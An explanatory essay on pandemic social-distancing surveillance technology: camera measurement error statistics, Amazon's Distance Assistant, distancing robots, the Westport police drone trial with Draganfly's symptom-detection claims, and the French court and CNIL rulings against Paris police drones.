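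P(measured gap < 2.0 m) = Φ((2.0 − 2.1) / 0.2) = Φ(−0.5) ≈ 0.31

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations from its centre. The camera wrongly flags this pair about 31% of the time. An operator can reduce false warnings by setting the software to warn only below 1.8 m, but it will then miss more real breaches.

| True gap | Does it break the 2.0 m rule? | Chance of a warning, set at 2.0 m | Chance of a warning, set at 1.8 m |
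|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | Yes | 99% | 93% |
| 1.7 m | Yes | 93% | 69% |
| 1.9 m | Yes | 69% | 31% |
| 2.1 m | No | 31% | 7% |
| 2.3 m | No | 7% | 1% |

Averaging several measurements reduces random errors. Saaybi and colleagues programmed their Covy robot to average each person's position over 20 images before calculating the gaps between people. If the errors in those images were independent, the standard deviation in the example would fall to about 0.045 m, and the software would wrongly flag the pair at 2.1 m only about 1% of the time. But averaging does not remove errors that are the same in every image, such as those from a badly measured floor plan. Software that warns as soon as any one image shows a gap below the limit would wrongly flag the same pair about 97% of the time over ten independent images.

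The Maryland team measured an average error of about 0.1 m in the distance between people. If those errors followed a bell curve, the standard deviation would be about 0.125 m, and the software would wrongly flag a pair standing 2.1 m apart in about 21% of measurements. The test conditions were favourable, because errors grew with distance and the fixed camera covered an area of only 4 by 4 m. Covy located people up to 5 m away to within 0.4 m on average, but at 16 m its average error was about 2.5 m, more than the gap that any of these rules required.

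Saaybi and colleagues also tested how well Covy classified pairs of people as too close or far enough apart. Outside simulation, its two vision methods had a precision of 90% and 93% and a sensitivity of 72% and 70%, so they missed more than a quarter of the breaches. In simulation, their sensitivity was 95% and 88%.

The team placed the two people too close together in half of the trials. In a public place, a smaller share of pairs would probably be too close, which would make the precision much lower. The method with 90% precision had an implied specificity of about 92%. If only one pair in twenty were too close, it would correctly flag about 36 of every 1,000 pairs and wrongly flag about 76, so its precision would be about 32%.

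### Amazon's Distance Assistant

Amazon introduced the Distance Assistant in June 2020 and described it as a 50-inch monitor with a camera, depth sensors and a computer, for building entrances and other places where many workers would see it. The monitor showed live video of workers as they walked past, with green circles around people at least 6 feet (1.83 m) from one another and red circles around people who were closer. In Australia, where Amazon used a limit of two metres, the circles turned yellow before they turned red.

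The engineers took the idea from roadside radar signs that show drivers their speed. Like those signs, the device detected a possible breach, judged whether it was a real one, and warned the people concerned without naming them or imposing a penalty. A worker affected by a measurement error therefore received only an undeserved red circle, although colleagues and supervisors nearby could see it too.

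It is less clear what the device recorded. Amazon's announcement does not mention storing video or identifying workers, and a computer in the unit processed the images, but neither fact rules out storage. A spokesperson quoted in VentureBeat's *Amazon unveils Distance Assistant* said the goal was to identify further improvements in distancing, not to help managers spot violations. This suggests that the company expected to learn something from the devices. Input's *Amazon's Distance Assistant uses AI to track warehouse social distancing* pointed out that Amazon had not explained what the device could report, and warned that the company could use the extra surveillance to penalise or fire workers.

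Carrier Management (2020) reported that the Distance Assistant also used footage from Amazon's buildings to find high-traffic areas, but Amazon's announcement attributes this to an earlier tool, which analysed camera footage for site managers. The Distance Assistant's screen gave information to workers, while the earlier tool gave it to their managers, so a worker could reasonably welcome the Distance Assistant and still distrust the earlier tool.

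Amazon said it was installing hundreds more units because employees valued the immediate feedback. It published no survey, and employees may be reluctant to criticise a safety device when their employer asks. Its relations with warehouse workers were poor at the time. VentureBeat reported that at least 19 had died of COVID-19, that thousands of employees had signed a petition for better protection and sick leave, and that Amazon had fired some who walked out over safety. According to GeekWire's *Amazon's Distance Assistant uses augmented reality*, the company had repeatedly declined to disclose how many of its workers were infected.

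The most detailed criticism is in *The Amazon Panopticon* (Delfanti, Radovac and Walker, 2021), a guide published by the union federation UNI Global Union. It describes the device as a public relations strategy and a reminder to workers that the company tracks their every move. It also calls the device part of a "facade of compliance", a phrase taken from coverage of a lawsuit. That coverage appeared about two weeks before Amazon announced the device, so the phrase originally referred to the company's other precautions.

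Their argument about causes is more persuasive. The workers in that lawsuit alleged that Amazon in effect required them to break the distancing rules, and Delfanti and colleagues report that workers had instead asked for reasonable work rates and adequate sick leave, among other things. If a high work rate or a narrow aisle pushes workers together, their managers have to fix it, because a red circle only shows workers that they are too close.

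Employers also had reasons to buy such systems even if the warnings did not make people move apart. Carrier Management reported that several firms considered camera software crucial to staying open because it would let them show insurers and regulators that they were monitoring and enforcing safe practices.

Amazon does not appear to have published any measurement of the device's effect. The units already measured the gaps between workers, so the company could easily have tested the effect by switching off some of the screens for a week, leaving the cameras running, and comparing how often people came too close with and without the circles.

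### A robot working with a fixed camera

The Maryland team combined a fixed camera with a small wheeled robot that carried its own camera and a 15-inch screen. When either camera detected people too close together, the robot drove to the largest group and displayed a request to move apart. In the main test, two people stood close together at each of 40 positions in a laboratory. The fixed camera could see 20 of the positions, and the robot worked in the area outside the fixed camera's view.

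| Breaches detected at 40 positions | Fixed camera alone | Robot alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stationary, nobody hidden | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Robot stationary, one person half hidden | 20 | 7 | 27 |
| Robot stationary, one person more than half hidden | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| Robot patrolling, one person at least half hidden | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The robot and the fixed camera did better together than either did alone, but this was almost certain because they covered different halves of the room. Comparing the stationary robot with the patrolling one is more informative. The stationary robot missed half of the 20 pairs in its part of the room when nobody was hidden, and most of them when one person partly hid the other. The patrolling robot eventually saw all of them from a better angle.

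The team also tested the combined system on two to six people walking around for a minute at a time. On average, it detected between 88% and 96.5% of the breaches. The team calculated these percentages by dividing the number of breaches detected by the actual number, so false detections would raise them, and every trial included at least one real breach. The result is good evidence that the system rarely missed groups in a small room, but it does not show how often the system would warn people who were keeping their distance.

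The study's tables also report "enforcements", a term that means only that the robot reached the two people who were too close together. It did so for every breach it detected among people standing still. The researchers had asked these people to stand where they did, and did not test whether the robot's message would persuade anyone to move.

People who were walking could easily get away from the robot. The team limited its speed to 0.65 m per second, about half normal walking speed. When a person crossed its view at 1 m per second, the robot's own camera lost track of them after about three seconds.

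### Households and other exceptions

Sathyamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot distinguish strangers from people who live together, so it asks everyone to keep 6 feet apart. This is not a measurement error. Their 2020 version describes the rule as a distance between people "who are not from the same household", and a pair therefore breaks it only if two things are true:

breach = (gap below the limit) and (different households)

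The camera measures the distance between people, but its images don't show who lives together, so it would flag a couple walking arm in arm even if its measurements were perfect. The 2021 version omits the words about households from its definition of distancing, which makes the written rule match what the software can check.

These errors could easily outnumber the others. Suppose that 100 pairs in a park stay within 2 m of each other for more than five seconds, and that 80 of them live together. A camera that measures distance and time perfectly would flag all 100, and its precision would be 20%. The time limit excludes strangers who pass each other, but it probably makes this problem worse because the remaining pairs are mostly people who chose to be together.

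*Autonomous Social Distancing in Urban Environments using a Quadruped Robot* says that a robot should not remind members of one family to move apart, and gives inferring people's relationships from their past behaviour as an aim. That might distinguish companions from strangers, but the rule allowed a couple to walk close together and not two friends from different homes. To apply it, the software would need to know who people are and where they live, which would mean adding facial recognition and a register of addresses, neither of which the robot had needed before. An officer can ask people whether they live together, although they may lie.

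Mistakenly warning people who live together to keep apart is a bigger problem in some settings than in others. Few warehouse colleagues share a home, so Amazon could apply its distance limit to nearly everyone. In a park, a family can ignore an unnecessary reminder, but the same mistake would be serious if the machine issued fines.

### Whether people follow a robot's advice

The quadruped study is unusual because its researchers took the robot out of the laboratory and watched what people did. The legged robot carried four cameras and a laser scanner, and patrolled a university campus and a park by itself. When it found a crowd, it walked to about five metres away and played a recorded request to keep a proper distance.

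The robot's software treated gaps below 2 m as dangerous and gaps between 2 and 4 m as a reason for caution, and it counted everyone within 4 m of a neighbour as part of a possible crowd. It therefore did not depend on precise measurement. Two people standing 2.1 m apart counted as part of a possible crowd whether the robot measured the gap as 1.9 m or 2.3 m. However, the robot could also approach people who were already keeping 2 m apart.

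About half of the people who interacted with the robot followed its suggestion. Most of the others glanced at it and walked away, and some stopped to look. The city had no COVID-19 patients at the time, and most of those who ignored the advice told the researchers that the pandemic was not severe enough to require distancing. Compliance might have been higher during an outbreak. Other people said that the robot did not seem friendly and that they just wanted to get away from it. Many were curious because it looked like something from science fiction, which could make distancing harder if people gather to watch.

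"About half" is also a vague result, because the paper does not give the number of people. If 5 out of 10 complied, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 76%. If 50 out of 100 did, the range would be about 40% to 60%, or somewhat wider because people in a group tend to move together. The researchers also did not observe similar crowds without the robot. Groups in a park often break up on their own, so the trial shows that some people will do what a robot suggests, but not how many moved because of it.

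The same team asked 218 adults, mostly students and staff of one Chinese university, to watch two videos of the robot approaching a crowd and to imagine being in it. Each participant heard one of four voices: a man's, a woman's, a child's or a neutral computer-generated one. The preprint of *Autonomous Social Distancing in Urban Environments using a Quadruped Robot* reports that trust in the robot averaged between 3.9 and 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, depending on the voice. The team measured trust partly with the statement "I would follow the advice that the surveillance robot gives me". The man's voice had the lowest average on every measure, but the differences in trust between the voices were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers chose the neutral voice for their robot.

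These scores look better than the result in the park. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different, but it is easy to agree with a robot in a video when you don't have to leave a conversation. The survey is better evidence that people did not object to the idea of such a robot than that they would obey one. It also described the robot as working during COVID-19, and people might answer differently about a machine that enforced a less urgent rule.

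### Infections and lasting habits

Neither robot study measured infections, and Amazon published no comparison of infections in warehouses with and without its screens. In the 2020 version of their paper, Sathyamoorthy and colleagues cite two computer simulations of influenza in workplaces. Keeping people at least 6 feet apart reduced the share who became infected by up to 39% in one simulation and by 11% to 20% in the other. Both simulations estimate the effect of people keeping their distance. A warning would have a smaller effect, because only some people respond to it.

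The effect of a warning would also depend on what people did after they left the camera's view. A worker might pass a screen at the entrance for a few seconds and then spend a whole shift elsewhere in the building. The screen could prevent many infections only if it changed the worker's habits. People who see a red circle every morning may get better at judging 6 feet, or they may stop noticing the circle after a week. The quadruped team reported that crowds became less dense when the robot spoke to them, but did not report whether people stayed apart after it moved on.

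Case counts from individual warehouses cannot show whether automated distance warnings reduced infections. The Markup's *Amazon Is Rolling Back COVID Protocols in Its Warehouses* (2021) reports a California worker's account of 28 COVID-19 notifications from Amazon's app in September 2021 and 24 in October. It was unclear how many cases each notification represented, and employees could have caught the virus at home.

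Amazon was in a better position than any research team to test whether the screens reduced infections. It planned to install hundreds of them within weeks, and VentureBeat cited a report that Amazon hoped to test most of its warehouse workers for the virus every two weeks. If it had randomly chosen which warehouses got the screens first, it could have compared their infection rates with those of the warehouses still waiting.

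## The police drone trial in Westport, Connecticut

In April 2020 the police in Westport, a coastal town of about 28,000 people near New York City, announced a trial of a drone that would measure the distance between people and look for fevers, coughs and rapid heartbeats. They withdrew from the trial two days later.

### From the test flight to the withdrawal

The first flight took place about a week before the announcement. Slate's *How Companies Tried to Use the Pandemic* (2021) reconstructs it from internal emails that a Columbia University project obtained through freedom of information requests. A police captain wanted to "take advantage" of a queue outside a Trader Joe's supermarket, where masked shoppers were standing 6 feet apart, and flew a drone over them. Neither the store nor the shoppers knew about the flight in advance.

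According to the emails, the drone picked up the shoppers' temperatures, but they contain no mention of anyone checking the readings. It could not measure heart or breathing rates because the shoppers wore masks. Draganfly, the Canadian company behind the technology, told Slate that the flight measured only distances. The emails are probably the better evidence because they were not written for the public.

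On 21 April the Westport Police Department announced the "Flatten the Curve Pilot Program" for beaches, train stations, parks and shopping centres. The department promised not to use facial recognition or fly over private yards. Cameron Chell, Draganfly's chief executive, described three phases in a VentureBeat interview that Draganfly republished. In the first, the drone would measure distances between people so that an officer watching the video could decide whether to separate a crowd. In the second, it would take anonymous health measurements. In the third, the police would switch from their own drones to Draganfly's.

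Residents objected at once, and one wrote to officials that the plan was "straight out of an Orwellian nightmare". The American Civil Liberties Union of Connecticut warned against companies that used the pandemic to market surveillance products. On 23 April the Westport Police Department (2020) withdrew from the trial, and Jim Marpe, the town's elected head, said people had perhaps misinterpreted the announcement.

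In Government Technology's *Public Concern Grounds COVID-19 Drone Pilot in Connecticut*, the police said they had received both positive and negative comments and did not want to divide the town. Slate found another possible reason for pulling out. The town's insurer had raised concerns about privacy and HIPAA, the American health information law, and had asked to see the contracts. The police intended to keep the drone only for measuring distances, but the town's leaders pulled out before the insurer had reviewed anything. That timing suggests that the protest mattered more than the insurer's concerns.

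### What the drone would measure

In its press release, Draganfly (2020) claimed that the technology could "accurately detect infectious conditions from a distance of 190 feet", or about 58 m. The drone would display temperature, heart rate and breathing rate, detect coughs and sneezes, and measure the distance between people. Draganfly also said that the software could detect high blood pressure and "make a diagnosis of disease".

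Draganfly had licensed the software for $1.5 million from a project of the University of South Australia and the Australian defence department. The university's team, led by Javaan Chahl, had worked on finding survivors in disaster zones and monitoring newborns without attaching sensors. *Noncontact Sensing of Contagion* (Khanam, Chahl and colleagues, 2021) reviews the methods for detecting COVID-19 symptoms from a distance. The table lists how a camera could make each measurement and what makes this harder from a drone.

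| Measurement | What the software looks for | Difficulty from a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Infrared radiation from the skin, ideally near the inner corner of the eye | Wind, sunlight and sweat change the reading |
| Heart rate | Slight changes in the colour of the face with each heartbeat | Movement and changing light have a larger effect than the pulse |
| Breathing rate | Movement of the chest, or warm and cool air at the nostrils | The camera moves too, and masks cover the nostrils |
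| Coughing | A sudden movement of the body, or the sound | Propellers are noisy, and laughing or talking can resemble a cough |
| Distance | Where people are standing on the ground | The view of the ground changes as the drone moves |

Measuring a heart rate from video works because blood absorbs light, so the skin darkens very slightly when a heartbeat pushes more blood into it. Al-Naji, Perera and Chahl (2017), in *Remote monitoring of cardiorespiratory signals from a hovering unmanned aerial vehicle*, averaged the green values of all the pixels in the face for each frame of the video:

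s(t) = (1/N) × Σ I(x, y, t)

Here I(x, y, t) is the green value of the pixel at position (x, y) at time t, and N is the number of pixels in the face. The software removes changes that are too slow or too fast to be a pulse and counts the peaks in what remains. Eighteen peaks in 15 seconds mean 72 beats per minute. The signal also contains a slower rhythm from breathing.

Chell said the system needed a stable view for 15 seconds. That is a short time for measuring breathing, since a person who breathes 16 times a minute takes only four breaths in it. Miscounting by one breath changes the result by four per minute. Khanam and colleagues put the normal adult rate at 14 to 20 breaths per minute and regard anyone above 20 as probably unwell, so counting one extra breath could make a healthy person look ill.

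It is much less clear how the drone would have measured temperature. Chell said that Draganfly had rejected thermal cameras because they measure skin temperature rather than core temperature. Chell also said that the company's system could get core temperature from a good view of the skin, but did not explain how. Khanam and colleagues favour thermal cameras for measuring temperature, but warn that many factors prevent the cameras from determining core temperature at a distance.

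### The evidence at 190 feet

The 190-foot figure probably comes from *Remote optical cardiopulmonary signal extraction with noise artifact removal, multiple subject detection* (Al Naji and Chahl, 2018), which reported measuring heart and breathing rates for up to six people and from up to 60 m away. Faine Greenwood, a drone researcher at Harvard, found that the long-distance result came from a stationary camera, as she explained in an article that The Wire Science republished. In the study's drone tests, the aircraft hovered 3 m from people who had to stay in place.

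The 2017 study also used a distance of 3 m. Its best method had a typical error of less than one heartbeat per minute on 15 healthy volunteers, which is impressive but is weak evidence that it would work on a crowd 58 m away. With the same lens, a face at 58 m covers about 1/370 as many pixels as it does at 3 m. A zoom lens can restore the detail, but it also magnifies the drone's shaking.

Chell told VentureBeat that a distance of 190 feet "has worked well" but required a drone costing about $35,000, while a $600 drone could work at about 20 feet. Nobody tested the claim in Westport, because the town would have used Draganfly's own drones only in the third phase.

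An independent team at RWTH Aachen University in Germany later tested a similar method outdoors. In *For Heart Rate Assessments from Drone Footage in Disaster Scenarios*, Mösch, Barz and colleagues (2023) recorded 18 seated volunteers twice each from 5 m away. They discarded 12 of the 36 recordings because the drone lost sight of the face or the camera overexposed it. In the others, the typical error (the root mean square) was 14.3 beats per minute. Khanam and colleagues cite a finding that the heart beats about 8.5 times more per minute for each degree Celsius of fever, so an error of that size could easily hide a fever or falsely suggest one. The day was very windy and the camera mount was not ideal, so better equipment might reduce the error. But the volunteers sat still with their faces uncovered, unlike shoppers in a queue.

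Good results on healthy people can also be misleading. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (2025) describes a team that used a ground robot to assess casualties in a competition. One of the team's programs for reading pulse from video seemed accurate at first, but further analysis suggested that it tended to report 72 to 78 beats per minute whatever the true rate. Such a program would do well in a test on resting volunteers but miss people with a rapid pulse. There is no evidence that Draganfly's software had this fault, but a test on healthy people might not have revealed it.

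The evidence for thermal cameras on drones was worse. Greenwood reports that FLIR, a leading manufacturer, generally recommended measuring people's temperature from no more than 1 to 1.6 m away. A 2019 test found that a thermal camera in flight was accurate to within 5 °C, while the US Food and Drug Administration recommends accuracy to within 0.5 °C for fever screening. The World Economic Forum's *Buzzkill* (2020) concluded that "fever-detecting drones don't work".

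Khanam and colleagues describe a program that detected coughing with a sensitivity of about 90% and a specificity of about 80%, but it worked from sound recordings. Draganfly's most plausible claim was that it could measure distance, since ordinary cameras could already do so. Chell called the distance data from Westport "very good" but gave no error rate.

### Why a fever is a poor sign of infection

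Even an accurate temperature reading would have been of limited use, because exercise and other illnesses also raise body temperature, and many infected people have no fever or have taken a drug that lowers it. Khanam and colleagues cite a study in which 78% of patients in hospital with COVID-19 had a temperature above 38 °C. The share was probably lower among infected people who felt well enough to go shopping. The review also cites an estimate that thermal scanners detect about 70% of fevers, although a few studies found only 4% to 30%.

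Suppose that 10 of 1,000 shoppers are infected, that 78% of those have a fever and that the scanner detects 70% of fevers. It would then flag five or six infected people. If it also flags 5% of the 990 uninfected shoppers, or about 50 people, then about 10% of the people it flags are infected. One crowd scanner in the review detected every fever but had a specificity of 36.4%. At that rate, it would flag about 630 of the uninfected shoppers.

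Chell replied, reasonably, that the drone would measure the health of a population, not pick out individuals. He expected it to miss about 15% of people in a large crowd because of lighting, clothing or skin tone. If the rate of apparent illness in an area rose from 0.02% one day to 1% the next, officials would have an early warning. Errors about individuals matter less for this purpose, as long as the error rate stays constant.

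But the change would be hard to see. With the scanner in the example, a rise in infections from 0.02% to 1% would increase the share of flagged people from about 5.0% to 5.5%. Warmer weather or an outbreak of flu could easily have a larger effect. A rate of 0.02% is also one person in 5,000, and the drone in Chell's example had only 22 people in view. Nor had Draganfly and the town consistently presented the drone as a tool for measuring populations. Marpe said in the company's press release that a major problem was "finding out who could be infected".

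### The objections if the sensors had worked

David McGuire, the director of the ACLU of Connecticut, said that towns should reject any new surveillance that public health professionals were not asking for. He said experts wanted more testing, distancing and support for hospitals, not surveillance technology. Biometric Update's *‘Pandemic drone’ tests to monitor for Covid-19 infections ends quickly* reported that Westport's police chief, Foti Koskinas, told reporters every police chief should be looking for new ways of doing things. That is a good argument for trying things out, but it does not address McGuire's objection. Perfect sensors would not address it either, because someone would still have to know what to do with a reading. The pilot's plan was to develop the policy during the flights, and the announcement did not say what an officer should do about a shopper with a fever.

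Draganfly had a commercial motive. It stressed that it had taken no payment for the initial test, but free trials are a normal way to find customers, and Chell wrote in an email that the company had sent the Trader Joe's video to its shareholders. The motive would matter much less if the drone worked, since a company can profit from a useful product. It mattered in Westport because the police relied on the seller's claims about accuracy. They repeated in their announcement that the method was "peer reviewed and clinically researched", which was true of the earlier experiments but not of a drone over a crowd.

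Perfect sensors would strengthen the privacy objection, because they would reveal more about each person's health. Michael Mina, a Harvard epidemiologist whom Greenwood interviewed, considered it unethical to diagnose people even partially against their will. Draganfly replied that its data were anonymous. Chell said the health phase would produce no video, only group figures such as the heart rates of the people in view. This would have been a substantial safeguard, but it did not apply to the first phase, in which an officer watched live video. Greenwood also noted that Draganfly's promotional videos clearly showed people's features. Even group figures could harm people if police responded to a high rate of symptoms in a poor neighbourhood with more surveillance.

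Better sensors could, however, remove one kind of unfairness. Chell admitted that darker skin could cause problems for the system. Mösch and colleagues explain that it reflects less light, which tends to make pulse readings from video less accurate.

Some critics objected to police drones regardless of what the drones measured. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Stateline that even sending a drone with a loudspeaker towards a crowd "normalizes policing and governance by robot". Police in Chula Vista, California, used such a drone to tell people in homeless encampments about health services. Slate reports that 28 people came forward after two flights, and that the police thought the first flight had saved them almost two days of work, but a homelessness advocate called the method invasive and disrespectful. Gregory McNeal, a law professor, told Stateline that such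 uses did not violate the US Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches, because people in public places cannot reasonably expect privacy. McNeal thought the larger question was whether society would accept them. Public protest decided the matter in Westport, while a French court ruled against police drones over Paris.

### What became of the product

The day after the withdrawal, Draganfly described the project as a "social distancing measurement test program" and did not mention fevers or coughs. The company then moved the technology from drones to kiosks. The Government of South Australia's *Grounded pandemic drone earns second chance in the US* reports that Alabama State University installed the first kiosks in August 2020 and that other universities and workplaces followed. The kiosks took temperatures with a thermal camera, the method that Chell had rejected for the drone.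 Thermal cameras are much better suited to kiosks than to drones because the person can stand close to the camera and the operator can control the lighting.

Chahl was also more cautious about the kiosks than Draganfly had been about the drone. "We hesitate to say it can diagnose COVID-19," Chahl said, adding that the machine showed whom to check again. The university also used cameras at five points to mark people in red or green according to their distance from others, much like Amazon's screens. Chahl said that distancing violations fell by about 50%, but the article gives no measurement method.

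In September 2023, an Instagram video suggested that drones were still scanning Westport's residents for COVID-19. Cercone (2023) checked with the police and Draganfly and rated the claim false in *No, there aren’t COVID-19 monitoring drones in Connecticut*. Draganfly's spokesperson said that no other city had used the technology to identify symptoms.

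## Police drones over Paris and the court ruling against them

Starting on 18 March 2020, police in Paris flew a drone every day to enforce the first French lockdown and the rules that followed it. Unlike in Westport, it took a court order to stop the flights. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, issued the order on 18 May. It based its decision on what the drones were able to do as well as on how the police said they used them.

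### How the police used the drone

France ordered people to stay at home from noon on 17 March, with a short list of exceptions. The Conseil d'État's *Ordonnance du 18 mai 2020* (2020) describes how the Paris police prefecture used drones to look for breaches. The prefecture had fifteen drones and used four for this, all DJI Mavic Enterprise models with a 3× optical zoom and a loudspeaker. Only one flew at a time, and it filmed for two to three hours a day on average.

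An operator in the police command centre chose a location. A pilot on site, accompanied by a deputy pilot and an officer to protect them, flew the drone there and sent back live video. If the video showed an illegal gathering or people in a place closed to the public, commanders could send a unit to disperse them. The police could also play messages through the drone's loudspeaker.

Police operated the drone remotely, without software to detect breaches, and it did not identify or fine anyone. Each flight required at least four people, but the drone let commanders look at a place before deciding whether to send a patrol. There seem to be no published figures on how many gatherings it found.

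Police elsewhere in France flew drones too. Opponents of the flights cited a Senate report that counted 251 surveillance flights nationwide between 24 March and 24 April, or about eight a day, according to Courthouse News' *French Court Outlaws Drone Use for Paris Virus Fight* (2020). La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, wrote of hundreds of drones in EDRi's *France* (2020), which is hard to reconcile with 251 flights unless that count leaves out flights that only broadcast messages. The group also wrote that police had used drones to watch protests before the pandemic, so the lockdown expanded an existing practice.

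### The order of 18 May 2020

La Quadrature du Net and the Ligue des droits de l'homme, a human rights group, sued on 2 May, a week after the press revealed the flights. They used an emergency procedure that lets a judge act within days, but only against a "serious and manifestly illegal" infringement of a fundamental freedom. A Paris judge rejected the request on 5 May, and the groups appealed.

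The interior ministry argued that the case no longer had any purpose, but the police were still flying drones, now to enforce the rules that had replaced the lockdown on 11 May. In a note dated 14 May, the day before the hearing, the prefecture said that its drones flew at 80 to 100 m and filmed with a wide angle, without zooming. It added that they "no longer" carried a memory card, which suggests that earlier flights could have recorded people.

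The court's reasoning had seven steps:

1. The aim was legitimate. The police wanted to find gatherings that broke the health rules, and in the circumstances this was necessary for public safety.
2. Flights that followed the note of 14 May did not in themselves seriously and manifestly infringe any of the freedoms at stake.
3. A 2016 European Union directive on police data defines personal data as information about a person who is identified or can be identified, directly or indirectly.
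4. The drones had a zoom and could fly lower than the note allowed, and they had no technical device to rule out identification in every case. Their images therefore counted as personal data.
5. Filming people, sending the images to the command centre and watching them there counted as processing personal data, even without a recording.
6. French law requires a ministerial order or a decree before the state processes personal data for such purposes, and the CNIL, the national data protection authority, must first publish an opinion on it. No such text existed.
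7. Because of the risk of misuse, operating the drones without this text was a serious and manifestly illegal infringement of the right to privacy.

The court stopped flights that it had just found acceptable (steps 2 and 7) because the police had written the note themselves and no law obliged them to keep to it. A decree would have bound them, and the CNIL would have commented on it first. The Conseil d'État allowed the state to resume flights if it either adopted such a text or equipped the drones so that nobody could identify the people filmed, whatever the purpose of the flight.

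The order applied at once and stopped all drone monitoring of the health rules in Paris until the state had taken one of the two steps. *French court rules on use of drones by Paris police* (2020), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, describes a looser order, suggesting that police could still use drones to find and disperse gatherings as long as they did not identify people. La Quadrature du Net had also asked the court to make the police destroy existing images and to set a penalty of 1,024 euros for each day they disobeyed, but the court did neither.

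The order was also narrow in that proportionality, the legal test of whether an intrusion is suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim, played only a small part in it. Because the judge found that the flights had no legal basis, he did not need to decide whether they were excessive. In an advisory opinion that September, the Conseil d'État noted that the order had not ruled on what other safeguards the flights might need. The government could therefore treat the order as instructions for making the flights legal.

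### Capability and stated use

The government had a reasonable case. People look small when filmed with a wide-angle lens from 80 m up, and unrecorded live video leaves nothing to search afterwards. Officials said they only wanted to know where to send patrols, and the first judge had accepted that the police were not processing personal data. For someone sitting in a park with friends, a patrol asking for papers would have been more intrusive than the drone.

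The court based its answer on the words "can be identified" in the directive. That wording concerns what someone could learn from the images, so a promise not to look closely does not settle the matter. The drone does not need facial recognition software either, because an officer watching a sharp picture may recognise a person without it.

There are also practical reasons to judge a camera by what it can do. The police wrote their note after the groups had sued and could have changed it after the hearing. People on the ground cannot tell whether a drone 90 m above them is using its zoom. The drones had no memory card, which protected people's privacy but also prevented a judge from checking later what the pilot had looked at.

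A rough calculation shows how far the permitted use was from the possible use. The width of a face in the image, in pixels, is proportional to the zoom divided by the distance. Suppose that a face is 5 pixels wide at 90 m without zoom, which is far too few to recognise anyone. If the pilot descends until the camera is 30 m away and zooms in three times, the width becomes

5 × 3 × (90 / 30) = 45 pixels

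and the face covers 81 times as many pixels as before.

Inspectors later confirmed that this concern was realistic. The CNIL's *Délibération SAN-2021-003 du 12 janvier 2021* (2021) reports that Paris police and two forces elsewhere had flown drones at heights between 30 and 120 m, with cameras that could enlarge the image six to twenty times. On 9 July 2020 the inspectors had the Paris police make a test flight and found that the camera could identify people. These findings do not prove that the police had broken their own note, since the range of heights covers three forces and several kinds of mission, but they do show that the note was the only safeguard against filming identifiable faces.

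The test brings nearly all police filming under data protection law, because almost any good camera could identify someone. That breadth is open to objection, but it only means that the state needs a published legal text before it films. Fixed street cameras already had rules of this kind. The Ligue des droits de l'homme pointed out in *Drones : la police interdite de vols* (2020) that operators had to position and set those cameras so that they did not film the entrances or interiors of buildings. A drone that moves across a city inevitably films such places.

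### Blurring software and protests

The Paris police continued to use drones over protests and other large events after the ruling, and tried to meet the court's second condition with software that blurred the people in the video. The ministry said the software had been running since the end of August 2020.

According to the Conseil d'État's *Décision n° 446155* (2020), the drone's unblurred video first went to a server, where software split it into single images and blurred the parts that could identify people. The software then reassembled the video and sent it to the command room.

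La Quadrature du Net sued again. On 4 November a Paris judge sided with the police because commanders received only blurred images. The Conseil d'État overturned this decision on 22 December, reasoning that the system processed personal data because it captured sharp images of people before blurring them. The court ordered the police to stop using drones to monitor gatherings on public roads in Paris until a legal text allowed it.

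This applies the reasoning of the May ruling to a more complicated system. The test is what the system collects, and blurring the picture on a commander's screen does not change that. Software that blurred the picture inside the camera might have been allowed, but the ministry told the CNIL that technical constraints ruled this out, and a pilot needs a clear picture to fly safely.

The blurring was also reversible. *France*, an article by Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, cites a media investigation that found the images easy to "unblur". An internal note that the ministry gave the CNIL, however, described unblurring as laborious. Only engineers with full access rights could do it, and they worked under a different command from the officers watching the protests. These limits would have made casual misuse less likely, but the separate chain of command was an organisational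 safeguard, and the May order had called for a technical one.

In its December ruling, the court observed that the minister had offered nothing to show that the police could not fully ensure safety at gatherings without drones. This was its only remark about necessity. It came in the part on whether the case was urgent, and the ban was to end as soon as a legal text authorised the flights. Statewatch therefore read too much into the ruling when it concluded that the drones were wrong in substance as well as procedure, and that a bill to authorise them had "lost all legitimacy". The remark was still awkward for the ministry, which told the CNIL in the same month that drones had become an undeniable operational necessity.

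### The regulator's sanction

The CNIL had written to the ministry about lockdown drones on 23 April 2020. After receiving no answer, it opened an investigation on 7 May into the Paris prefecture, a police station in Cergy-Pontoise, north-west of the capital, and the gendarmerie of Haute-Garonne, in the south-west.

The investigation found that, besides patrolling during lockdown, Paris police had used drones to watch drug dealing, scout locations before arrests, and monitor protests and dangerous street riding. In criminal investigations, they had recorded people without blurring them.

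On 12 January 2021 the CNIL found that the ministry had broken the law by using drones without a legal text authorising the flights, not carrying out an impact assessment, and not properly informing the public. The law requires an impact assessment, a study of risks to people's rights, before high-risk uses of data. The CNIL considered the risk especially high at protests, where a person's presence can reveal political opinions, religious beliefs or union membership. On informing the public, two of the forces replied that people knew about the drone because it told them to disperse. The Paris police had made no arrangements to inform anyone.

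The ministry first told the CNIL that the drones processed no personal data, and later argued that it had acted in good faith because the law was uncertain. The second argument has some merit, because Paris judges had ruled for the police twice. But at a hearing on 10 December 2020, almost seven months after the Conseil d'État had required a legal text, the ministry said it would not stop using camera drones, even temporarily.

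The CNIL gave this refusal as a reason for adding an injunction to its public reprimand. The injunction barred the ministry from collecting personal data by drone for policing until a legal framework allowed it. This extended the ban from two uses in Paris to police drones throughout France. The law does not let the CNIL attach a daily penalty to an injunction against the state, so the sanction embarrassed the ministry but carried no fine. Bloomberg's *France Bans Police Camera Drones Used to Enforce Lockdown* (2021) reported the activists' complaint that the ministry had kept using drones despite both court rulings.

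### From prohibition to authorisation

Parliament was already working on the missing text. In April 2021, answering a written question from the deputy Pires Beaune (2020), the ministry pointed to Article 22 of a "global security" bill that both chambers had passed at first reading. That May, the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, struck down the bill's provisions on police drones. The Council upheld a second law, of 24 January 2022, with some restrictions, and a decree of 19 April 2023 set out the details.

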